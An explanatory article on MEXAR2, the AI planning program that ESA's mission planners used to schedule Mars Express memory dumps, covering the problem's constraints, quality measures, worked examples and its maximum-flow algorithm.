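# MEXAR2: planning the Mars Express data downlink, and why its operators accepted the tool

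## Why Mars Express needed a plan for sending its data home

MEXAR2 is a planning program that the Institute of Cognitive Science and Technology in Rome (ISTC-CNR) built for the European Space Agency (ESA). Mars Express, an ESA spacecraft orbiting Mars, stores its measurements in on-board memory and sends them to Earth later. MEXAR2 works out which stored data to send and when. It produces a *dump plan*, a timed list of commands for transmitting specific parts of the memory. Human mission planners set the conditions for the plan and decide which plan to use. They began using the program daily in February 2005.

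MEXAR2 uses methods from planning and scheduling, a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program searches for a set of timed actions that stays within given limits. Few space missions used such programs in daily operations at the time, and ESA had hardly any. Nearly everything published about MEXAR2, including the estimate that it halved the planners' work on dump plans, comes from its developers or from ESA, their customer.

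### Observing or transmitting

Mars Express, ESA's first mission to another planet, left Earth on 2 June 2003 and reached Mars on 25 December. Its seven scientific instruments include a stereo camera, several spectrometers, a radar that probes below the surface, and ASPERA, which measures charged particles around the planet. From May 2004 the spacecraft orbited Mars every 6 hours and 43 minutes on an elliptical path that ranged from about 270 km to more than 10,000 km above the surface.

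The dish antenna is fixed to one face of the spacecraft and the cameras and spectrometers point out from another, so the whole spacecraft has to turn to aim either. In normal operation, it can point at Mars to observe or at Earth to transmit, but not both at once. This leaves roughly one and a half to three hours of observing per orbit, most of it near the closest approach, according to *Mars Express*, a review of the mission's first twenty years (Cardesin-Moinelo, Godfrey and colleagues, 2024). The exceptions are ASPERA, which runs almost continuously, and the radio science experiment, which uses the radio link to Earth as its measuring instrument.

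Data that Mars Express cannot send immediately has to wait in memory until the spacecraft turns to Earth, which engineers call store-and-forward operation. All the planning has to account for a trade-off, because transmitting takes time away from observing, while more observing produces more data to transmit. ESA's planners therefore budgeted transmission time much like electrical power.

### The memory

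The spacecraft's memory is divided into *packet stores*, sections of fixed capacity that are each reserved for one instrument or one kind of data. *Using an Artificial Intelligence Tool to Perform Science Data Downlink Planning*, which Rabenau, Cesta and colleagues from ESA's side of the project wrote with two of the developers, gives the fullest description of it. Each instrument has one science store, except the camera, which has two. The science stores range from 300 Mbit to 4 Gbit (a Mbit is a million bits, a Gbit a thousand million) and can hold about two days of typical output.

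The instrument writes data to a science store in a loop, so when the store is full, new data replace the oldest. This loss, called *overwriting*, is what the planning tries to prevent. The spacecraft empties a store by opening it, reading for a set time and closing it again, so a plan can send part of the contents in one session and the rest in a later one.

*Housekeeping data*, the records of the spacecraft's own condition, go into smaller stores of 5 to 200 Mbit. When one of these stores is full, new data are lost and the older data stay. The stores come in pairs, A and B. At midnight the spacecraft switches from one to the other, then sends everything in the previous day's store to Earth. These data take priority over science data and should be sent as early in the day as possible, because engineers rely on them to check that the spacecraft is safe. The memory can send from only one store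 at a time, so sending housekeeping data delays the science data waiting behind it.

*MEXAR2 Support to Space Mission Planners*, an article by the developers (Cesta, Cortellessa and colleagues) in the research magazine ERCIM News, puts the memory's total capacity at about 9.4 Gbit, a little under 1.2 gigabytes, and average data production at 2–3 Gbit a day. At that rate, the whole memory could hold three to five days of data. But the stores cannot share space, as *User Interaction with an Automated Solver* (Cortellessa, Cesta and colleagues, 2004) notes. The camera can produce close to 1 Gbit in a single file, and if its store is nearly full when that file arrives, free room in the spectrometers' stores does not help.

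Scientists could request an overwritten observation again, but the new one would not be quite the same. No two orbits cover the same spot on the surface in the same light and from the same distance, according to *Mars Express science planning and operations and their accuracy*, a set of slides by Pischel, Hoffmann and colleagues, who planned the observations.

### Windows and data rates

Transmission also needs an antenna on Earth. Mars Express used ESA's 35-metre dish at New Norcia in Australia and the antennas of NASA's Deep Space Network. The plans that Rabenau and colleagues describe averaged four tracking sessions a day. Transmission is rarely continuous throughout a session. The spacecraft may pass behind Mars or enter the planet's shadow, where the transmitter is off. Maintenance takes up some of the time, and planners would also interrupt a session to observe Mars when the view was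 good. The remaining periods, in which the spacecraft can transmit at a known rate, are called *downlink windows* and last from less than half an hour to several hours.

The rate depends mostly on how far Mars is from Earth, and also on the size of the receiving antenna, so it can change from one window to the next. Rabenau and colleagues give a range of 28 to 182 kilobits per second (kbps). The article in ERCIM News gives 45 kbps as the lowest rate, with the same maximum. The lower figure fits better with the slides of Pischel and colleagues, who put the capacity of a 35-metre antenna at 0.8 to 5.2 Gbit for eight hours of transmission a day. That is what 28 and 182 kbps deliver. Simple arithmetic shows how much the rate matters:

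| Data rate | Data sent in eight hours | Time to send a 1 Gbit camera file |
|---|---|---|
| 28 kbps | 0.8 Gbit | 9.9 hours |
| 45 kbps | 1.3 Gbit | 6.2 hours |
| 182 kbps | 5.2 Gbit | 1.5 hours |

An average day's output of 2–3 Gbit can easily be sent in eight hours at the highest data rate, but not at the lowest. Planners could schedule fewer observations when Mars was far away, so output in those months may have been below the average. But even when a week's output matched the amount that could be sent, timing could still cause problems if a large observation came shortly before a long gap between downlink windows, or if a window with a low data rate came just as an onboard store was filling up.

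The mission also produced far more data than the 500 Mbit of science data a day that its designers had committed to. Additional ground stations let the spacecraft send more, and scientists filled the extra capacity until the volume reached several Gbit a day when the data rate allowed. Slides from ESA (2013) show that the volume was still well above the requirement years later, at 50–100 Gbit a month against 16. According to Rabenau and colleagues, the observation plan very often used the whole channel during the first phase of the mission, leaving little or no time to resend data after a failed transmission.

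### From observation request to commands

To plan the dumps, the planners needed to know how much data the instruments would produce and when. They relied on *observation requests*, which ESA calls payload operation requests. Each request described one planned instrument operation and the changing rate at which it should generate data. Its times were relative to an event in the orbit, usually the closest approach to Mars, so the planners needed a separate file of predicted orbit events to convert them to clock times. A 28-day plan could contain more than 400 requests.

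Several groups worked on these requests. The instrument teams, at research institutes in cities such as Berlin, Rome, Kiruna and Orsay near Paris, said what they wanted to observe. Science planners combined these proposals into one programme. In the early years they worked at ESTEC, ESA's technical centre in the Netherlands, and at the Rutherford Appleton Laboratory in England; a centre near Madrid later took over. The mission planners and the flight dynamics specialists, who handle the spacecraft's orbit and orientation, were at ESOC, ESA's operations centre in Darmstadt, Germany. According to Cortellessa and colleagues, scientists, mission planners and flight dynamics experts negotiated over each request until it was given a start time or rejected.

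Planning went from coarse to fine. The medium-term plan covered 28 days and fixed where the spacecraft would point and when each instrument would be on. In their slides, Pischel and colleagues give the calendar for one of these plans, for 14 March to 11 April 2005. Work on it began on 29 December 2004. The first version of the pointing plan was due on 12 January, two months before the first observation under it, and ESOC then had until 15 February to check it and settle the final version. After that, the teams prepared detailed instrument commands in four weekly batches, with about two weeks of work on each and three more days for the last short-term checks. Pischel and colleagues list long lead times as a problem, and warn that the ground stations' schedules could change late, which would remove or shift downlink windows the plan relied on.

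The dump commands themselves came last. In Cesta, Cortellessa and colleagues (2006), in *MEXAR2*, the developers report that planners made a short-term plan every one or two days and sent it up with the other commands. This is a faster rhythm than the weekly batches of instrument commands. It made sense for dumps, because the contents of the memory were hard to predict. Instruments compress their data before storing them, and how well compression works depends on what they observe. A rough, varied landscape may take up more room than a smooth one. For some instruments the actual volume differed from the prediction by 10% or more, according to Rabenau and colleagues. When the planners learned that more data had accumulated than expected, they had to recompute the dump plan quickly, before the next commands went up. (By 2024 the short-term cycle had become weekly, as Cardesin-Moinelo and colleagues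 describe it, and planners made the detailed dump plan during the medium-term stage.)

Erhard Rabenau worked at ESOC for the British contractor NOVA Space Associates and is the first author of the paper on MEXAR2's use in mission planning. Alessandro Donati headed ESOC's office for advanced mission concepts and technologies. In Italy, Amedeo Cesta led a group with Gabriella Cortellessa, Simone Fratini, Angelo Oddi and Nicola Policella. They had studied the dump problem for ESA before the launch, and in 2002 they delivered a first prototype, MEXAR, which never went into operation. The supplier and the customer were closely connected. Rabenau and Donati wrote about the tool with Cesta and Oddi, and by 2008 Policella was a research fellow at ESOC.

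### Planning by hand, then with a Visual Basic tool

On the way to Mars, and during the first checks in orbit, staff scheduled every dump by hand. They soon gave this up because of the workload and what Rabenau and colleagues call "the unlimited potential for error". Staff had to track more than a dozen stores at once, each filling at its own pace, and fit the commands for all of them, one store at a time, into windows of different lengths and data rates.

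A small Visual Basic program came next and did part of the job. It read the list of downlink windows from the medium-term plan and a table in which the planners set how much data each instrument could send on a given day. From these it produced a dump plan and the matching requests for ESOC's main planning system. The program ran on an ordinary PC, so staff had to move its files across a firewall in both directions. They tracked the fill levels of the stores in an Excel spreadsheet.

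The shares set how much data an instrument could send in a day but took no account of when it produced that data. Suppose the camera has a share of 600 Mbit, the good windows fall in the morning and the camera observes in the afternoon. The day's total looks right, but the morning dump contains no new images, and the afternoon's images remain in the store as the next day's observations approach. The planner would have to notice this in the spreadsheet, change the shares and run the program again. Rabenau and colleagues report that it usually took several such rounds to reach a workable plan. It was also hard to spread dumps over more than one day. As the instruments produced more data, it became more important to send the data soon after an observation, but planners could not specify this through the shares.

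The limits of the planning method affected the mission's rules. At first, all data had to reach Earth within a day of being produced. A later rule required only that data be sent from memory before new data overwrote them. Rabenau and colleagues explain that the stricter rule existed mostly because of restrictions in the processing needed to make a dump plan. The stores could hold two days of typical data, but for a time the planners could not make full use of that capacity.

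Accounts differ on how much the earlier software did. The developers write that it had a secondary role and only checked constraints. Rabenau and colleagues write that it generated plans, but from figures that people had to adjust by hand. Their account is more detailed and draws on the operators' experience, so "semi-automatic" is probably the fair description. MEXAR2 replaced this semi-automatic procedure, so any time it saved should be measured against that rather than against planning entirely by hand.

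When the developers renewed contact with the planning team in June 2004, they learned that the first six months around Mars had badly overloaded it, with several people working continuously on the data dumps. According to the article in ERCIM News, the old procedure quite often forced staff to work overtime. Donati, in ESA's *Artificial intelligence boosts science from Mars* (2008), called the work tedious and said that it had never quite ended the occasional permanent loss of valuable data, though he gave no figure. These sources all had a stake in the new tool. The science planners had less of one, and slides by Pischel and colleagues from around early 2005 also list data overflow on board among the mission's problems, connecting it with periods of low data rate. The order and timing of the dumps affected how much data reached Earth even in those periods, when no planning program could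 make the link faster.

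## What makes a dump plan valid, and what makes it good

Before a program could take over the timing of the dumps, the developers had to define the problem exactly. They did so with ESA's mission planners in a study that began in November 2000, and called the problem the Mars Express Memory Dumping Problem. A plan is *valid* if it stays within certain fixed limits, such as the size of each packet store. Usually many plans are valid, so the planners also need a way to tell which is best.

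### Stores, windows and dumps

In the definition Cesta and colleagues published in 2006, each packet store has a capacity and a priority, which is a number for how much its data matter. Each downlink window has a single data rate, so if the rate changes during a session, the session counts as two windows.

Two kinds of event change the contents of a store. A *store operation* adds a known amount of data all at once, when an observation ends. An observation request that feeds several stores becomes several store operations. A *dump* sends a known amount of data from one store to Earth between a start time and an end time. The science plan fixes the store operations, so a solution is a list of dumps.

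Real instruments fill their stores gradually, but adding all the data at once does little harm for Mars Express, which rarely transmits while it observes. A store is usually fullest at the end of an observation either way. The simplification works less well for ASPERA, which keeps measuring while the antenna points at Earth. It would fail on Rosetta, ESA's comet mission, whose instruments kept filling the memory during long transmissions. *An Efficient Approach to Data Transfer Scheduling for Long Range Space Exploration* (Hebrard, Artigues and colleagues, 2022) therefore describes each instrument's output as a rate that varies over time.

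### The limits on a valid plan

A valid plan has to meet five conditions:

- No packet store ever holds more than its capacity, so no data are overwritten.
- Every dump lies inside a downlink window and sends no more than the window's data rate allows.
- No two dumps overlap.
- All data reach Earth within the planning period, except for science data that still fit in their stores at the end.
- Each housekeeping store is emptied by the end of the day, in one uninterrupted dump.

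Because of the exception for leftover science data, a plan can be valid even if it ends with every science store full, although the next plan then starts with no free room in those stores.

The housekeeping condition is strict because, according to Rabenau and colleagues, a housekeeping dump covers the full size of the store, however little data it contains. Dumping the largest housekeeping store, 200 Mbit, takes 18 minutes at 182 kbps and two hours at 28 kbps. At low data rates, such a dump does not fit in the shorter downlink windows.

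The definition left out some of the spacecraft's memory. The standard format for observation requests allowed only one store per instrument, so the predicted data volumes did not include the camera's second store. Planners could add rules for data the requests did not cover, such as one that added an entry to an auxiliary store each time the camera took images.

Sometimes no valid plan exists, because the instruments will produce more data than the windows can carry and the stores can hold. The planners still need a plan for those days, and Cesta and colleagues write that the program always has to produce one, even if some data will be lost. The goal is then to keep the amount of overwritten data as small as possible, rather than to prevent overwriting entirely.

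### Four measures of quality

*Data lost* is the amount of stored data that new data will overwrite if everything goes as predicted. Cesta and colleagues treat it as the main measure because the mission planners cared most about avoiding such losses.

The next measure of a plan's quality is the *number of commands*. A plan with more commands takes longer to send to the spacecraft and takes up more room on board. Cesta, Cortellessa and colleagues explain in *Continuous Plan Management Support for Space Missions* that commands wait in a memory area of limited size until their execution time, along with the commands for everything else the spacecraft does.

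*Robustness* concerns predictions that turn out wrong. Oddi and Policella (2007), in *Improving Robustness of Spacecraft Downlink Schedules*, name two things that planners cannot know exactly in advance: how much data an observation will produce, and the data rate of the link. Their measure is based on how full the stores get. If $u_i(t)$ is the amount of data in store $i$ at time $t$, and $c_i$ is the store's capacity, the robustness of a plan $S$ is

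$$r(S) = \max_{i,\,t} \frac{u_i(t)}{c_i}$$

This is the highest fill level that any store reaches at any time. A plan that peaks at 84% is more robust than one that peaks at 100%. Hebrard and colleagues state the same goal as maximizing the smallest free margin.

*Weighted delivery delay* is the time from the end of an observation until all its data are on Earth, averaged so that important data count for more. The first prototype, MEXAR, tried to minimise delay, and Cortellessa and colleagues then described an acceptable delay as the mission planners' goal. By 2006 it mattered much less. Rabenau and colleagues write that early delivery was "not a mission requirement" but a by-product of the method MEXAR2 used. Cesta and colleagues' list of quality measures doesn't include delay, only how well a plan follows the stores' priorities. Weighting the delays by priority expresses a similar preference.

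The usual order of priority was therefore data lost, then the number of commands, followed by robustness and timely delivery of important data. "Data lost" covers only the losses that the predictions imply, while robustness guards against losses they miss. A strict ranking would therefore put a plan that saves one command ahead of a safer plan, even if the shorter plan filled a store to capacity. Righini and Tresoldi (2010), in *A mathematical programming solution to the Mars Express memory dumping problem*, ranked only the first two of their four objectives and treated the other two as a trade-off.

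### An invented example

This invented example leaves out housekeeping data. A camera store can hold 1,000 Mbit and contains 800. A spectrometer store can hold 400 Mbit and contains 300. There are two downlink windows, each two hours long at 100 kbps, so each can carry 720 Mbit. Between the two windows, the camera adds 600 Mbit to its store and the spectrometer adds 200 Mbit to its own.

Without any dumps, the camera store would need room for 1,400 Mbit and the spectrometer store for 500. The first window must therefore take at least 400 Mbit from the camera store and at least 100 from the spectrometer store. That leaves 220 Mbit of the window to divide freely. The table compares four ways of using the whole window:

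| Sent in first window (camera / spectrometer) | Camera store after new data | Spectrometer store after new data | Loss if both instruments produce 10% more | Largest overrun without loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 620 / 100 Mbit | 780 Mbit (78%) | 400 Mbit (100%) | 20 Mbit | 0% |
| 557 / 163 Mbit | 843 Mbit (84%) | 337 Mbit (84%) | none | 26% |
| 565 / 155 Mbit | 835 Mbit (84%) | 345 Mbit (86%) | none | 27.5% |
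| 420 / 300 Mbit | 980 Mbit (98%) | 200 Mbit (50%) | 40 Mbit | 3% |

All four plans are valid. None loses data if the predictions are right, and each needs two dumps in the first window, the minimum here. The plans tie on the two highest-ranked measures, but they differ greatly in what happens when the instruments produce more data than expected.

The 620/100 split sends as much camera data as the limits allow, but fills the spectrometer store completely. If the spectrometer produces 220 Mbit instead of 200, the extra 20 Mbit overwrite the oldest data in its store, while the camera store still has room that the spectrometer cannot use. The 557/163 split fills both stores to about 84%. This is the most robust split possible in the example, because the two stores together must hold 1,180 Mbit out of 1,400, and any other split that uses the whole window leaves one of them fuller.

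The 565/155 split has a slightly worse robustness score, 86%, but can withstand a slightly larger overrun. The score depends on the free share of each store, while the size of an overrun depends on how much data arrives. The camera's new data equal 60% of its store and the spectrometer's 50%, so the camera needs a little more spare room. The difference is trivial here, but it would matter more if one instrument's output were easy to predict and another's were not, because the score counts a free megabit the same for both.

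The 420/300 split suits a planner who wants complete observations early. It empties the spectrometer store in the first window, so scientists get all its data without waiting for the second. But it leaves the camera store nearly full, and an overrun of 10% would mean losing 40 Mbit of images.

The order of dumps within a window also doesn't affect the score. Suppose the link fails for the last twelve minutes of the first window, a loss of 72 Mbit. With the 557/163 split, nothing is overwritten if the camera dump comes last. If the spectrometer dump comes last, only 91 Mbit of its data reach Earth and new data later overwrite 9 Mbit. Both orders have the same predicted peak of 84%. Hebrard and colleagues raise a related objection to stopping dumps at precise times. If data arrive or leave at a different rate than expected, a store may be much fuller or emptier than planned when its dump stops,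 and transmission time may be wasted. They prefer to give each store a priority in each window and let the spacecraft send data in that order.

### How hard it is to find the best plan

The example can be solved with a few lines of arithmetic, but a 28-day plan with four sessions a day and a dozen stores involves more than 1,300 such amounts, and each affects how full a store will be in every later window. Oddi, Policella and colleagues showed in *Constraint-Based Random Search for Solving Spacecraft Downlink Scheduling Problems* (2005) that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size.

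However, the difficulty depends on what the plan has to achieve. The problem is much easier if the only decision is how much to send from each store in each window and the only goal is robustness. All its limits are then simple sums, and Righini and Tresoldi found provably best plans with linear programming, a standard method for such problems. Counting commands makes the problem harder again, because a dump either takes place or does not. For this fuller problem, they needed a model with whole-number variables.

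Researchers still use the robustness measure for other spacecraft. Rouzot, Artigues and colleagues (2026), in *Scheduling Data Transfers with Priorities for Space Missions*, look for the priorities that give the lowest memory peak on missions where each store has a priority in each window. They prove that this version of the problem is strongly NP-hard, so it stays hard even when all its numbers are small. Their method is the first that can prove a solution optimal, though so far only for small cases.

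### Valid in the model and safe on board

A valid plan prevents overwriting only if the predictions behind it hold. Cesta and colleagues note in ERCIM News that planners usually computed dump plans for the nominal output of each observation. The definition also treats data as delivered once the spacecraft has sent them, although a ground station may fail to receive them. MEXAR2 therefore listed the unused parts of the downlink windows, and Rabenau and colleagues write that the operations team could use this time to recover data lost in transmission. A plan does not score better on any of the four quality measures for leaving this time free.

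Validity is also different from the safety of the spacecraft. Overwriting a spectrometer's measurements loses scientific data but does not endanger Mars Express. Late housekeeping data can endanger it, and the housekeeping condition is the only one in the list meant to protect the spacecraft. The definition does not cover temperature, electrical power or the direction the spacecraft points, which other parts of the planning process handled. MEXAR2 wrote a template rather than the final spacecraft commands. ESOC's mission planning software turned this template into a request for spacecraft operations, using settings from its own database.

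The memory itself could also fail. In mid-August 2011, a fault in the on-board memory system put Mars Express into safe mode, in which a spacecraft runs only its essential functions. The fault was permanent, according to ESA's *Return to full science operations* (2012), and science operations stopped while the control team devised a new way of commanding the spacecraft. Full science operations had resumed by February 2012. A dump plan could have met all five conditions on the day of the fault, since none of them covers a memory failure.

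## How MEXAR2 built a plan

MEXAR2 first decided how much data to send from each packet store in each downlink window, then turned those amounts into timed commands. Almost all the difficulty lay in choosing the amounts. The program used a trial-and-error search for housekeeping data and a *maximum-flow* calculation for science data. Maximum flow is a standard method for finding how much can pass through a network whose links have limited capacity. ESA's *Advanced Planning for Spacecraft Data Downlink and Telecommands Uplink* calls the techniques constraint programming and flow-network modelling. Cesta and colleagues published an outline of the algorithm in 2006.

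### Reading the input files

A planner first chose the days to plan and a configuration, which listed the input files. One file contained the downlink windows and their data rates. Others contained the observation requests, the predicted orbit events, and the names, sizes and priorities of the packet stores.

According to Rabenau and colleagues, the most important change from the Visual Basic tool was that MEXAR2 read the data rates in the requests and so accounted for when the data would arrive. Suppose a request has the camera write data at 1,000 kbps for ten minutes, starting 12 minutes before the closest approach to Mars. If the orbit file puts the closest approach at 14:05, the program adds 600 Mbit to the camera store at 14:03, when the observation ends.

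The model treats the steady stream of housekeeping data as a series of equal deposits. *Optimization Algorithms for Data Transmission Planning and Scheduling Problems* (Tresoldi, 2007), a University of Milan thesis that Donati helped to supervise, explains that a stream with rate $r$ becomes a deposit of $rT$ at the end of every period of length $T$. It also explains that the model starts a new time interval whenever data arrive or the data rate changes, so everything the spacecraft can send in an interval is already on board when the interval starts.

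The program also needed the amount of data in each store at the start of the plan. The planner could enter these amounts or, if the new plan directly followed the last one, let the program take them from the previous session. The carried-over amounts were predictions, so if an observation had produced more data than expected, the next plan would start from too low a level unless the planner corrected it. The planner could also include requests from a chosen number of orbits before the first day, to account for instruments that were already recording when the plan began.

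### Placing the housekeeping dumps

MEXAR2 placed the housekeeping dumps first. Each one has to fit whole into a single window, so a poor choice for one store can leave no room for another. For example, a day might have two windows, with room for 200 and 150 Mbit, and two housekeeping stores of 100 and 200 Mbit. If the program puts the smaller dump in the first window, the larger one no longer fits in either. The program then has to move the smaller dump to the second window and put the larger one in the first. A search that goes back to an earlier choice whenever it reaches a dead end is called *backtracking*.

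A maximum-flow calculation would give the wrong answer here because it treats data as freely divisible. It could assign half of the 200 Mbit store to each window, and everything would appear to fit.

Planners could have the search take the priorities of the housekeeping stores into account. For a rival planning method, Tresoldi used a simpler rule that put each housekeeping dump in the first window with enough room and never revisited that choice. This gets the data to Earth early, as the engineers wanted, but on the imagined day it works only if the rule handles the larger store first.

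### Science data as a flow

The science stores share the transmission time left after the housekeeping dumps. The spacecraft can split a science store's data across windows, so the liquid comparison works for these data. Oddi and Policella showed that a plan without loss exists when the maximum flow equals the total data to dump. In *Generating High Quality Schedules for a Spacecraft Memory Downlink Problem* (2003), Oddi, Policella and colleagues had used local and random search, which can find good plans but does not by itself prove that no better one exists. The flow calculation gives an exact answer quickly, partly because it does not count commands.

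Tresoldi restates Oddi and Policella's model as a set of equations. Let $x_{ij}$ be the amount sent from store $i$ in window $j$, $d_{ij}$ the new data that arrive after that window, and $y_{ij}$ the amount in the store once they have arrived. Then

$$y_{ij} = y_{i,j-1} - x_{ij} + d_{ij}$$

The spacecraft cannot send more than the store contains, so $x_{ij}$ lies between 0 and $y_{i,j-1}$. The store's contents cannot exceed its capacity, so $y_{ij} \le c_i$. And the amounts sent from all stores in one window cannot add up to more than the window can carry, $b_j$:

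$$\sum_i x_{ij} \le b_j$$

These are the rules of a flow network. Data enter the network, some go to Earth while the rest stay on board, and no link carries more than its capacity.

In the earlier example with a camera and a spectrometer, the stores start with 1,100 Mbit and another 800 Mbit arrive between the two windows, so 1,900 Mbit enter the network. Data count as leaving the network if they reach Earth or are still in a store at the end, and a valid plan may leave science data in a store. The limits on the stores apply just after the new data arrive, when the stores are fullest.

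The table lists the main links of this network, reconstructed from Tresoldi's equations. Oddi and Policella may have drawn theirs differently. The first column of flows shows the most robust plan in the original example. The second shows a case where the first window is half as long and the camera has priority.

| Link | Capacity (Mbit) | Flow with the full first window | Flow with half the first window |
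|---|---|---|---|
| Camera data on board at the start | 800 | 800 | 760 |
| Spectrometer data on board at the start | 300 | 300 | 200 |
| New camera data | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| New spectrometer data | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| First window to Earth | 720, or 360 when halved | 720 | 360 |
| Camera store after the new data arrive | 1,000 | 843 | 1,000 |
| Spectrometer store after the new data arrive | 400 | 337 | 400 |
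| Second window to Earth | 720 | 720 | 720 |
| Data still on board at the end | 1,400 | 460 | 680 |
| **Total flow** | | **1,900** | **1,760** |

With the full first window, the flow equals the data that enter, so nothing is lost. But a flow of 1,900 Mbit does not require the spacecraft to send data early, since the total would be the same if the first window carried only 500 Mbit and the rest waited on board. The early delivery that Rabenau and colleagues noted may occur because many flow algorithms try the shortest routes through the network first, and the shortest route to Earth is through the next window.

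### When the first window is too short

Halving the first window to 360 Mbit makes data loss unavoidable, because the spacecraft still has to send at least 500 Mbit before the new data arrive, 140 Mbit more than the window can carry.

Tresoldi cites the Ford–Fulkerson algorithm as a classical method for such problems. The algorithm sends data along any route with spare capacity, then tries to increase the total by rerouting some of the data. Suppose it first empties the spectrometer store, which takes 300 Mbit of the window and leaves 60 for the camera. With the new images, the camera store would need to hold 1,340 Mbit, 340 more than it can, while the spectrometer store would be half empty. The algorithm can therefore keep 200 Mbit of spectrometer data on board and send 200 Mbit of camera data instead, which reduces the loss from 340 Mbit to 140.

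No other rerouting can improve on that. Every megabit has to pass either through the first window or through one of the two stores after the new data arrive. Together these three links can carry 360 + 1,000 + 400 = 1,760 Mbit, which equals the flow the algorithm has found. These links form a *cut*, and the maximum flow in a network always equals the capacity of its smallest cut. The cut also shows where the bottleneck is. A longer second window would not save any data, because it opens after the loss has happened. If the second window were the short one, the spacecraft could still avoid any loss, but it would end the period with 820 Mbit on board instead of 460.

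The flow fixes the total loss at 140 Mbit, but the priorities determine how that loss is divided between the instruments. If the camera comes first, it gets the whole window, but its store still overflows by 40 Mbit and the spectrometer's overflows by 100 Mbit. If the spectrometer comes first, it needs only 100 Mbit of the window to avoid loss. The camera gets the other 260 Mbit and loses 140 Mbit of data.

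Cesta and colleagues list priority as an input to the flow step but do not explain how the program used it. A standard approach is to route the most important store's data first, and then allow only rerouting that keeps all of that data routed. This gives both results above and keeps the total loss as small as possible. Simply emptying the most important store first would not do this, as the bad start with the spectrometer shows.

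The priorities apply to whole stores, so they cannot protect old images that scientists value more than the new ones.

### Trying again, and always returning a plan

If the flow carried all the science data, MEXAR2 moved on to the commands. Otherwise it looked for another arrangement of the housekeeping dumps and calculated the flow again. Rearranging the dumps can help because they take time away from particular windows.

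In the original example, each window can carry 720 Mbit. If 250 Mbit of housekeeping data are added to the first window, 470 Mbit remain for science data that need at least 500, so 30 Mbit are lost. Moving the housekeeping dumps to the second window prevents the loss but delays data that engineers want early in the day. Neither Cesta and colleagues nor Rabenau and colleagues explain how the program weighed that delay against lost science data.

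The program repeated the two steps until it had placed all the data or had no other housekeeping arrangement left to try. Taken literally, the second condition could keep it running impractically long, because a two-week plan with three housekeeping stores and four windows a day has up to $64^{14}$ arrangements, or about $10^{25}$. Many of them would break a limit early in the search, but the working program probably also had some way to stop sooner.

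The program could produce a plan however the search ended. A maximum flow always exists, even when it is smaller than the amount of data, so the program always has an allocation from which to write commands. The spacecraft can carry out a plan based on this smaller flow, but the plan does not prevent all overwriting. A statistics file gave the planners the predicted loss, along with the amounts of data produced, sent and left on board.

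The published outline has no step for comparing incomplete plans, so each new attempt replaces the last one even if its loss is larger. The flow calculation finds the smallest loss for a given housekeeping arrangement, but the final arrangement may not be the best one.

### Writing the commands

The lower level took a list of data amounts for each window, divided each amount by the data rate to get the length of its dump, and placed the dumps one after another. In the example's most robust plan, the first window carries 557 Mbit of camera data and 163 Mbit of spectrometer data at 100 kbps. These dumps take 5,570 and 1,630 seconds, which exactly fills the two-hour window. If the camera has the higher priority, its dump goes first.

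Cesta and colleagues write that this step cannot fail. The amounts already fit within the window's capacity, so the durations fit within its length. All the data are on board when the window opens, so no dump has to wait for an observation to finish. Any order of dumps therefore works, so the program can use the priorities to choose one without searching.

The guarantee holds only if the calculated capacity matches the time actually available. If the spacecraft needs a pause between two dumps, for example, the program has to subtract that pause before choosing the amounts. The file describing the packet stores also included delay times, but Rabenau and colleagues do not say which delays these were.

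MEXAR2 produced the command template for ESOC's planning system and a dump plan that showed the data rate, duration, amount sent and amount remaining for each dump. It also produced a list that combined the dumps with the arrival of new data, so that planners could follow the fill levels in a spreadsheet or a graphical viewer.

### Four settings for changing the plan

Planners could influence the result through four solver settings: an input threshold, priorities, robustness cycles and a minimum dump duration. They needed these settings partly because the flow calculation treats many plans as equally good. In the original example, it does not distinguish the plan that fills the spectrometer store completely from the one that leaves both stores 16% free.

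MEXAR2 used an *input threshold* to group small deposits of data. An observation request could produce a long series of them, and without grouping the program might schedule a separate dump for each. Planners set the threshold as a percentage of the store's capacity. The program added up successive deposits until they reached that size, then treated them as a single deposit made at the time of the last one. This shortened both the calculation and the list of commands. In Cesta and colleagues' tests, it roughly halved the number of deposits.

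The drawback is that some data are on board before they appear in the model. Suppose a 1,000 Mbit store has a threshold of 5%, and an instrument writes 10 Mbit at a time. The program adds 50 Mbit to the model only after the fifth deposit. If a window opens after the fourth, the model may show 970 Mbit in the store when the real total would be 1,010. The spacecraft has then overwritten 10 Mbit before the first dump, even though the plan predicted no loss. The program also cannot schedule a dump of the four deposits in that window, because the model does not include them yet. A higher threshold makes both effects larger.

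*Priorities* get important data to Earth sooner and protect it when some data has to be lost, but the other stores have to wait and may become very full. In the original example, putting the camera first leads to the plan that sends 620 Mbit of camera data and leaves the spectrometer store full. Planners could switch priorities off for a run without deleting them from the configuration.

*Robustness cycles* are used to lower such peaks, in a procedure Oddi and Policella call iterative levelling. Each cycle finds the fullest store in the plan, lowers that store's capacity slightly in the network and recalculates the flow. If the flow still carries all the data, the new plan has a lower peak and the cycle can be repeated. Starting from the plan with the full spectrometer store, the first cycle might lower that store's limit from 400 to 380 Mbit. The program then has to send at least 120 Mbit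 of spectrometer data in the first window instead of 100. Further cycles bring the two stores closer together until both are about 84% full. At a limit of exactly 84%, they could hold 1,176 Mbit between them, 4 Mbit less than they need to, so the levelling has to stop just above that.

Each cycle requires solving another flow problem, which takes more time. Levelling can also delay important data. The camera now gets 557 Mbit of the first window rather than 620. Levelling can add commands too, because it tends to divide a window among several stores. Cesta and colleagues describe the basic, priority-based and robust methods as separate algorithms, which makes sense because their goals can conflict. When loss is unavoidable, levelling helps little. In the case with the halved window, any plan that minimises loss fills both stores completely.

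The *minimum dump duration* prevents very short dumps, which use up a command to send little data. The smallest dump allowed increases with the data rate. A five-minute minimum rules out dumps of less than 8.4 Mbit at 28 kbps and less than 54.6 Mbit at 182 kbps. Small amounts of data may therefore stay on board longer, and short gaps in the windows may go unused.

A minimum duration can also cause data loss. In the plan that gives the camera 620 Mbit of the first window, the spectrometer dump lasts just under 17 minutes. With a 20-minute minimum, the program would have to lengthen the dump or leave it out, and leaving it out would lose 100 Mbit. The flow calculation cannot prevent this by itself, because it can cap the amount of data in a dump but cannot express the rule that a dump must be either zero or at least 20 minutes long.

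### What the model left out

The best-known gap in the model was the camera's second packet store, which the observation requests did not cover. Planners could fill such gaps with event files, which could add a dump on a particular day, repeat one every day, or link one to the arrival of data in a different store. The last option suited the camera. People had to write these rules and keep them up to date. If the camera's rule reserved too little time, the second store could overflow even though the plan showed no loss.

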